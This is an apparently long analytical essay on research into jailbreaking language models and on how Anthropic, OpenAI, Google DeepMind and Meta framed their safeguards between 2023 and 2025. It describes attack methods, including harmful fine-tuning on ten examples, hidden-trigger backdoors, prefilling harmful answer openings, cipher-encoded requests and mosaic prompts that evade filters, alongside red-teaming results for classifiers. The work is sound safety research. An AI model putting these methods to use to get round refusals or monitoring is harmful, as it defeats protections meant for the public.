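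Wei and colleagues did think that different training might help, such as building human values into the original training instead of adding them afterwards. They also couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called their two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and described the causes as insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues' evidence is strong against treating the 82 per cent figure as a measure of protection from misusers. It is weaker, but still considerable, against the hope that a few more rounds of the same training would solve the problem.

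### Ten examples and twenty cents

A customer can also change the model itself by *fine-tuning* it, which means training the finished model further on their own examples. By late 2023 OpenAI sold this as a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and anyone could fine-tune Meta's open-weight Llama 2. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affected refusals, using 330 harmful instructions based on OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share that got a 5.

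| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 with no harmful content, teaching obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to run through OpenAI's service and, as far as the researchers could tell, triggered none of its checks. A stricter check on customers' data might have caught them, since GPT-4 classified a larger set of such examples as harmful when prompted. That check would have been less likely to catch the obedience examples, which neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

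The Alpaca result involves no attacker. A company could fine-tune a chatbot for a school on innocent data and weaken its refusals without noticing. As with deliberate misuse, the developer's refusal rate describes only the version it tested, and a customer may be running a different one.

Testing a model after a customer has fine-tuned it would help, but tests can miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2 per cent of the instructions as written and to 63.3 per cent when the trigger was present, so a routine test would have missed most of the problem. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data also helped. Adding a hundred refusals to a hundred harmful examples cut the rate of the most harmful answers from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, which was still more than ten times the rate before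 fine-tuning.

### Refusals a few words deep

Why so few examples do so much damage became clearer the following year. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore

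P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that before refusal training a model always begins a harmful answer when asked for one, and finishes half of those it begins. If training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1 per cent but doesn't change the chance of finishing, harmful answers fall from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The model would do very well on a refusal test, but if anything got it past the opening, it would still finish the harmful answer half the time.

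Versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 per cent of test instructions, respectively. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rates fell to as low as 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, because text that begins with a refusal normally continues as one. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has refusal training, almost never gave harmful answers by itself, but did so 42.1 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

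The paper offers a plausible explanation for this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to make a bomb and then switch to a refusal partway through. Once a model has learned to open with an apology, it seldom produces a harmful opening during the trial-and-error stage, so the training has few chances to penalise what would come next.

Whether an outsider can exploit this weakness depends partly on the service. Anyone running an open-weight model controls how its answers begin. At the time, Anthropic also let customers supply the start of Claude's answers, as a convenience. A developer can remove that option without retraining the model, because it is part of the interface.

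Qi and colleagues also found that further training could partly correct the fault. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. Supplying five harmful tokens then worked 2.8 per cent of the time, down from 42.1 per cent. The success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on its original test set. A later automated attack by Huang and colleagues, which exploits the randomness in how a model picks its words, had its success rate fall from 84.3 to 1.0 per cent on its own original test set. The model lost very little usefulness on a standard comparison.

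A 19 per cent success rate is still high for an attack that a computer can run unattended, and fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the improved model. To counter such fine-tuning, the researchers tried limiting how far it could alter the first five tokens of the model's answers. With this limit, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time after training on a hundred harmful examples, against 88.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could impose the limit on its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

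Later papers have continued in this direction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content becomes easier to detect in a model's internal state as an answer goes on, even though the output may not reflect this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training that suppresses unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. These results suggest that the shallowness of refusals in 2023 is not a permanent feature of language models.

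### However rare, a bad answer can be brought back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring back harmful answers, however rare training has made them.

They treat the model's output, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

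The weight α measures how prominent the ill-behaved part is before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ moves the odds towards P₋. If sentences add an average of at least β to the logarithm of the odds, *n* sentences multiply the odds by at least about e^(βn), which soon outweighs even a tiny α.

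The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the ill-behaved part averages no better than some negative score γ. A prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's average below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes.

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, making α much smaller adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. Take β = 7 and ε = 0.1. If α is one in a billion, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If the developer makes α a thousand times smaller, it gives 4.5, and the attacker needs five. Generating a thousand answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one also adds about one sentence. These values are illustrative, but they lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In their experiment, a version of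 Llama 2 lost its good behaviour after roughly three sentences.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, so it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. It requires α to be above zero, which excludes any behaviour that the developer has removed entirely. It also requires the two parts of the model to stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so the experiments used a separately trained model as a stand-in. The experiments tested only agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theorem applies only to the model's next sentence, so neither shows that a prompt could elicit forty correct steps of laboratory work.

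The proof also concerns a model without safeguards such as a filter, a limit on prompt length or a ban after repeated attempts. The paper notes that better training lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, so a cap on length could in theory protect a model. It also conjectures that human-feedback training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would raise β and make the behaviour easier to elicit.

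A developer can still truthfully say that harmful answers are rare, but the theorem undermines the inference that an attacker therefore can't elicit them.

### Filters have limits too

The obvious next step is to filter the model's output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examined how much such a filter could guarantee and reached a discouraging conclusion. The paper defines censorship as a rule that passes permitted text and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. Its main target is *semantic* censorship, in which the filter judges what a text means.

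One argument in the paper uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some specified way. A filter that must recognise all malicious code faces this problem. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but the long struggle to detect viruses suggests that the problem is still hard in practice.

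Their other argument is that a filter can't identify a harmful answer disguised in code without the user's code. Suppose a model can follow instructions to disguise its answer, and the user knows how to undo the disguise. The filter checks only the disguised text, and any innocent text could stand for a harmful one under some code. If the filter must treat a disguised harmful text as harmful, it has to block everything or allow everything.

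This proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, which models in 2023 often couldn't do without help from other software. It also assumes that the filter checks only the output. The strict version of the result doesn't apply to a filter that reads the user's instructions along with the answer, as one of Anthropic's later classifiers does.

*Mosaic prompts*, in which the user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them afterwards, are harder to defend against. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but a function that encrypts files is ordinary software. A filter that judges each answer separately would allow each piece. The paper shows how a user could extract a forbidden text even from a system that allows only two different answers, by learning one binary digit per request.

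That extreme case is a good argument for the other layers. At eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. An output filter would not detect this, but even a crude check on account activity would. Mosaic prompts also require a user who knows how the pieces fit together, so they are most useful to people who already know much of the subject.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat preventing harmful output as a computer security problem. Security engineers routinely use access controls and monitoring to protect systems they can't prove safe. The researchers acknowledged that better filters still make an attacker's work harder. Their results count against any claim that a filter *prevents* harmful output, and they apply to the layered safeguards of later years as much as to the chatbots of 2023.

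### Misuse without a jailbreak

All this research is about getting answers that a model should have refused. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who misuse models often don't need such answers. Whether an output is dangerous, they argue, usually depends on what somebody does with it, and the model doesn't have that information.

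Phishing is their best example. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment, but so might a real email from her manager. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. Refusal training can't supply that missing information, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites are better placed to stop phishing because they work where the attack arrives.

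They make a similar argument about biology. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory technique, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. This example is less convincing, because certainty is a very high standard. A model that refuses the most specific questions about weapons may still hinder an attacker without much affecting legitimate biologists. Their view that the information was readily available online, and that the laboratory work was the hard part, was also a judgement about the models of early 2024.

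The essay allows some exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but a correction withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't know whether the subject consented. The correction added that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, unlike refusing all emails. This suggests that the case for a refusal depends less on whether the model can identify the bad requests than on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would block.

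Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They particularly favour monitoring by the company that hosts the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to accept or refuse each one as it arrives. They also criticise developers for publishing almost no evidence of how well their monitoring worked.

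Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the service, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. This seems right, but the phishing example still largely holds.

The strongest argument for caring about the model's own behaviour comes from open-weight models run on private computers, where the only safeguards left are those in the weights. These models are also the easiest to fine-tune. Their refusals can still reduce accidents and casual misuse, but a developer can't honestly cite the refusal rate as evidence of protection against someone willing to fine-tune the model. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

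## How developers' language changed between July 2023 and the end of 2024

On 27 July 2023 Zou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, published an automated attack on chatbots. Using open-weight models, they had found long strings of odd characters that, when added to a forbidden request, got both those models and closed chatbots to comply. They had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week, so each company had a few days to decide what to say.

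Metz (2023) reported the companies' replies in the New York Times. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said, "We are consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks." Elijah Lawal of Google said the company had "built important guardrails into Bard" and would keep improving them.

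OpenAI's reply discusses only the model, although the company had recommended monitoring when it launched GPT-4 four months earlier. Google's "guardrails" could mean refusals, filters or both. Anthropic went further a few days later, when Sellitto told Wired that the company was trying to strengthen the model's own guardrails and also investigating "additional layers of defense".

These short press statements are weak evidence of the companies' plans, but they do show that when researchers publicly broke the models' refusals, the companies' first response was mostly to promise better refusals. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution". The companies could block the strings he and his colleagues had found, but anyone could generate more.

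### Anthropic ties safeguards to dangerous abilities

Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic (2023) made a different kind of promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September. It committed to stronger safeguards once a model became capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe, by which it meant harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would delay the model or pause training.

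The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet add much to what a search engine offers. A model reaches level 3 when access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

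At level 2, the deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, a usage policy, a way for users to report dangerous outputs, and a classifier. Anthropic wrote that its website, its API and its distribution partners "currently use a classifier model" to identify harmful prompts and answers. Its launch post for Claude 2, two months earlier, had not mentioned a classifier, so a reader of that post would have underestimated what Anthropic was doing.

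Anthropic then separated what a model is able to do from what it will agree to do, which the launch posts had treated as one question. Refusal training doesn't count when Anthropic decides whether a model has reached level 3, so a model that knows how to make a weapon is still a level 3 model even if it refuses to explain how. According to the policy, somebody who stole the model could "almost certainly" remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, for less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train.

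Anthropic considers refusals again when it decides whether it can release the model, but only as part of the service. The main test at level 3 is red teaming by world-class experts and prompt engineers, with refusals and misuse detection switched on. The service passes only if the experts can't extract good enough information, often enough, to significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected the red teaming to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It also suggested controlled experiments in which similar groups of people attempt a task with and without the model.

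This is in effect a requirement to resist jailbreaks, since the experts would use them, and it is much more demanding than a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. In case jailbreaks still succeeded, Anthropic also planned to run classifiers as a "defense in depth" addition to refusals, keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and fix newly discovered jailbreaks promptly. As an example of "promptly", it suggested half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If a user would need at least 60 days of help from a jailbroken model to build a weapon, Anthropic would have 30 days to fix the jailbreak. The rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody reporting or detecting the jailbreak soon after attackers start using it.

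### OpenAI scores risk before and after safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would rate each risk low, medium, high or critical, once before applying safeguards and once after. Aleksander Madry, who led the work, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that "we really need to have science".

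The rating before safeguards is meant to show the worst that a model could do, so OpenAI would test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, without any safeguards. For weapons, "high" means, among other things, that the model gives meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course. If a model is rated high, OpenAI must secure it against theft and can't release it until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium". OpenAI can't continue developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards, except to make it safer.

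OpenAI lists refusals among the possible safeguards, along with restricting the model to trusted users, removing material from the training data and alerting distribution partners. It doesn't say how many of these a high-risk model needs, or which ones. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), published in February 2025, adds usage policies, usage monitoring and enforcement to the examples.

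The second rating, for the model with safeguards, is the weak point because OpenAI planned to use the same tests as for the model without them. For example, a test might ask for instructions for making a pathogen, which the unsafeguarded model supplies. The safeguarded model refuses and scores zero, so its risk seems to have dropped from high to medium. But if a published jailbreak would recover the instructions, the safeguards do very little to stop an attacker who knows about it.

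OpenAI said it would also try to test the "worst known case" with safeguards in place. A conscientious tester would take that to include jailbreaks, but the framework doesn't state this. It doesn't specify how many hours to test, how skilled the attackers should be, or what success rate the safeguards must beat. It mentions "jailbreak monitoring" once, in a list of OpenAI's existing practices. Independent auditors were supposed to check the ratings at intervals chosen by an internal advisory group, but they would have had no written standard for robustness.

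### Google DeepMind sets a target but not a trigger

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. The company planned to have it working by early 2025. The *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". One is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind aimed to run early-warning tests each time a model's effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

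It then describes four levels of protection for a model in use:

- Level 0 is the existing practice of safety fine-tuning and general filters.
- Level 1 aims the usual safeguards at the specific dangerous ability, with periodic red teaming to see whether they are adequate.
- Level 2 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind would set a target for robustness, based on how many incidents it could tolerate, and would release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met the target.
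- Level 3 would give high confidence that nobody can reach the dangerous ability at all. Google DeepMind calls the technical means of achieving this "an open research problem".

In the level 3 entry, written in May 2024, one of the largest developers admitted that it did not know how to release a model while reliably keeping a dangerous ability from its users. This is unusually frank for a corporate safety policy. The level 2 entry is also more honest than a claim of prevention, because the developer set a target number of incidents above zero and so assumed that some misuse would succeed.

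However, the framework doesn't specify which level applies to which ability, and Google DeepMind left that to later versions. The company promises to write a response plan when a model sets off an early warning, and the levels are "illustrative" options for that plan. A model that could help an amateur with a biological weapon might therefore get level 1, which has no pass mark, or level 2, which does.

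These three policies soon became a model for others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess their models for severe risks and apply safeguards where necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies by then.

### A British test of current models

The frameworks were about future models. On 20 May 2024, three days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) published test results for five large language models that people were already using. It identified the models, all from major developers, only by colours.

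The institute asked each model harmful questions, some from a public test set called HarmBench and some written by its own staff. It asked them plainly and then with simple attacks, and graded whether the model complied. Most of the models complied fairly rarely when asked plainly, though one answered 28 per cent of the staff-written questions. When the institute used its own attacks and tried each question five times, every model answered almost every question at least once. The institute concluded that all five remained "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

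Five attempts is a small number for an attacker. The tests came ten months after the companies had promised the New York Times that they would make their models more robust, and the results closely match what Wei and colleagues had found for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

The tests were limited as evidence about misuse. They measured whether the models' refusals could be bypassed, but not whether a developer would have noticed the tester and closed the account. Because the institute withheld the models' names, readers couldn't compare any result with a particular developer's system card, and no developer had to publicly account for its score.

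### Anthropic's revision: an attacker who keeps trying

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a version that states the difference between its two levels in a new way. Level 2 "reduces the prevalence of misuse", while level 3 must make the service robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. A refusal rate could support the claim for level 2, because prevalence is an average over users, but not the claim for level 3, where the user keeps trying after the first refusal.

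A model reaches the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons and then use them. Such a model needs the level 3 safeguards both for its use and for the security of its weights. Anthropic set no such threshold for offensive hacking and promised only to keep assessing it, although the 2023 version had named cybersecurity among the minimum subjects for level 3 red teaming.

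Anthropic has to satisfy seven criteria to release a model at level 3. These include mapping the ways an adversary could misuse the service, building a series of defences that each catch what earlier ones miss, and deciding in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable. For the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic must now provide evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that makes them much more able to cause a catastrophe than they would be with other available tools.

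Anthropic dropped the expectation of many dozens of hours of expert testing per topic. It explains in a footnote that a principled pass mark depends on other factors, such as how good the monitoring is and how quickly the company can respond to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that Anthropic closes within an afternoon is much less dangerous than one that works for six months, and a test of refusals alone would treat them the same. But the older wording gave outsiders something to check. Anthropic now decides how much testing is enough, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision after consulting others.

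The revision also requires Anthropic to allow for the failure of refusals when it measures how dangerous a model is. Its testers "should assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities", so they must test versions of the model without refusal training. The policy had never relied on refusals for this purpose, but Anthropic now treats jailbreaks as an ordinary planning assumption.

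| Policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | What the developer must then do | Is resistance to jailbreaks required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Expert red teaming, classifiers, 30-day logs, prompt repair of jailbreaks | Yes, by the whole service in expert tests |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A "high" rating before safeguards | Secure the weights, and hold release until the rating falls to "medium" | Not explicitly |
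| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | An early warning of a critical capability | Write a response plan, choosing among the levels | Only if it chooses deployment level 2 or above |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | Meet seven criteria for use, and secure the weights | Yes, against persistent misuse, though an occasional jailbreak may succeed |

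### The four layers planned for level 3

Anthropic published the revised policy with a "non-binding" description of the safeguards it was building for level 3. The description, which is still on Anthropic's (2026) page of policy changes, sets out "four main layers", each meant to catch misuse that gets past the others.

*Access controls* come first. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. When a partner has a legitimate need for looser ones, such as a group doing safety tests, Anthropic vets how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial its intended use is. Anthropic says this vetting compensates for the safeguards it relaxes.

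*Real-time classifiers* check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The one that checks the answer updates its score with each token. Anthropic planned to keep retraining these classifiers on new jailbreaks and disguises found through monitoring, red teams and bug bounties.

*Asynchronous monitoring* means checking conversations without making the user wait, so the check can be more thorough. In Anthropic's example, a cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, scans everything and passes anything suspicious to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This partly provides the parity between safeguard and model that Wei and colleagues had asked for. The first scan is the weak spot, because a disguised request that Haiku doesn't flag never reaches Sonnet.

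*Jailbreak detection and rapid response* deals with attacks that have already worked. Once monitoring or an outside researcher finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains the classifiers against it and tests the result. If it can't do that immediately, it can reinforce the model's limits by changing its instructions. Difficult cases go to human reviewers.

Refusal training isn't one of the four. Anthropic hadn't abandoned it, since the level 3 requirements add to those for level 2, and the revised policy gives refusals as an example of a layer. But the company's first launch post had presented Claude as the product of research into "harmless" AI, and it was now describing its strongest planned protection almost entirely as measures around the model.

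The plan gave no performance figures, such as what share of jailbreaks the classifiers should stop, how many innocent users they might block, or how many hours a rapid response could take. It was still a design that Anthropic had not yet needed to run at level 3, and the company first did so in May 2025.

The arrangement also depended on recognising a level 3 model in time. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But a level 3 model that tests mistakenly placed at level 2 would keep the level 2 safeguards, even if the plan for level 3 was good.

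### Meta's advice to people it cannot supervise

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model and reported that it had put the chat version through safety fine-tuning and red teaming. On roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters found that the chat version broke the safety guidelines about as rarely as competing models, or more rarely. This was a claim about the model itself, and it may well have been true of the version Meta tested.

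Meta's language moved in the same direction as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In July 2023, its guide to Llama 2 suggested that developers use filters. In December it released Llama Guard, a classifier for prompts and answers, and recommended that developers filter everything going into and out of their language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, it told developers that language models were not designed to be deployed on their own and needed further safeguards around them.

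Meta's advice to use a filter works only if whoever runs the model follows it. A company building a customer-service chatbot has good reasons to do so, but somebody who wants help with a crime has none and can run the model on his own computer without the filter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* argued that letting anyone download Llama 2 left Meta unable to guard against malicious use. The center was involved in the July attack, so it wasn't a neutral observer, but rival developers' policies support its argument. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a level 3 model might never pass its red-teaming requirement if the weights were public, and Google DeepMind warned that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into a model or deployed with it.

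Meta defended openness by arguing that it would speed up progress and help people understand the risks. The July attack illustrates both sides of that argument. Zou and colleagues needed open models to discover a weakness that closed models shared, but once they had published the method, anyone could use open models the same way.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

Developers were still working on refusals. In December 2024 OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues. The paper describes a new way to train refusals in *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

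In earlier methods a developer's written rules shaped the ratings, and the model had to infer the rules from which answers scored well. OpenAI now taught the model the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and asks it to work out an answer with the policy in view.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
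3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what is left: the request, the reasoning that cites the policy, and the answer. The model has to learn to recall the policy unprompted.
4. In a final stage of trial and error, the grading model rewards answers that follow the policy. It doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because OpenAI didn't want to train the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

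The procedure needs no human-written example answers. In the paper's main illustration, a user hides a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model to reply in the same cipher. The model decodes the message, identifies it in its reasoning as a request for help evading the police, recalls the policy on illicit advice and refuses.

This directly addresses one of the explanations for jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*, that GPT-4 could read encoded requests but its refusal training hadn't covered them. A model that first works out what a request means can apply a rule it learned from ordinary English. It can also reconsider before it starts its answer, which matters if refusal training otherwise affects only the first few words.

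OpenAI claimed that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over to kinds of prompts it hadn't included. Achieving both improvements is impressive because improving one had usually made the other worse. But the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, which relied heavily on known jailbreaks. An attacker who has read OpenAI's paper can target the model's reasoning, for instance by supplying a convincing story in which the policy permits an answer. The history of defences for image classifiers suggests waiting for tests against such attacks before believing the larger claims.

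### Four questions for the o1 system card

OpenAI had published o1's system card on 5 December, about two weeks before the paper.

In the card, OpenAI's safety claims are mostly about the model. OpenAI credits deliberative alignment with state-of-the-art results on certain tests, including tests of known jailbreaks. It also reports the risk ratings that its Preparedness Framework requires, which are medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

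On OpenAI's harder set of disallowed requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for GPT-4o. These absolute rates are more useful than only the relative figure given at GPT-4's launch ("82 per cent less likely"), but they are still averages over a fixed list of requests.

OpenAI acknowledges that better reasoning improves refusals but also brings new risks, and that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Its claim about jailbreaks covers only known ones.

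OpenAI cites moderation classifiers, monitoring for violations of its usage policies, and investigations of serious misuse as safeguards for when a refusal fails. It gives no figure for how much misuse any of these catches.

According to the card, OpenAI's advisory group was cautious and gave o1 the same risk ratings after safeguards as before them. The group didn't need to count the refusals as reducing risk, because the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model rated medium without any reduction. If a model were rated high before safeguards, OpenAI would have to argue that its safeguards held attackers back.

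## Anthropic since 2025: classifiers and access rules around a model that can be jailbroken

In October 2024 Anthropic promised that if a model could significantly help amateurs make weapons, it would release the model only with safeguards that withstood persistent misuse. In February 2025 it published evidence that such safeguards were possible, in a post and a paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a user's prompts and the model's answers. In the post, Anthropic conceded that its models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and that, as far as it knew, there were "still no fully robust deep-learning models in production".

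In preliminary experiments, Anthropic's researchers tried to improve the model's refusals by using successful attacks to train away harmful behaviour. This training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code, so the researchers turned to separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the method, which needs few examples from real users:

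1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category, together with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. One also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
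4. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what legitimate use looks like.
5. It fine-tunes one language model on the results to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate fresh training data without waiting for examples from real traffic.

The output classifier has the harder job, because it must judge an answer that isn't finished. After each token *t*, the classifier estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The main part of the training penalty is then

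−Σₜ [*y* ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)].

The classifier keeps this sum low by detecting a harmful answer early. In use, the service cuts the answer off as soon as *p*ₜ passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework.

### How the classifiers held up

Anthropic first had people try to jailbreak a prototype of its classifiers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based partly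 on hours they reported themselves. Its headline figure of over 3,000 hours reflects the cautious, lower end of that interval.

Nobody got all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Whether this means nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition, because nine of the 113 reports got more than six answers at that standard, which is most of the questions. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report got more than five. Anthropic believes the top scorers had mostly exploited the grader rather than bypassed the classifiers, by rephrasing questions to sound innocent or drawing out very long answers that scored points through length. That is plausible, but if so, the grading was too loose to establish how much real help got through.

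The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts to see what each safeguard added. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no refusal training and about 14 per cent against the ordinary Claude. An input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. Refusal training did very little to stop these attacks, although the test did not measure its effect on people who ask plainly and give up. The starting rate was probably low because red teamers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters.

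For the automated test, Anthropic built a more practical system with smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. According to the post, the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The paper reports results on 5,681 held-out attempts, which used disguises absent from the classifiers' training. Jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent with the classifiers on. The 86 per cent is higher than a normal failure rate because Anthropic had discarded prompts that didn't work even on a model without refusals.

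The new system refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The system also required 23.7 per cent more computation. These are good results, but the system that had withstood the human attackers was a different one.

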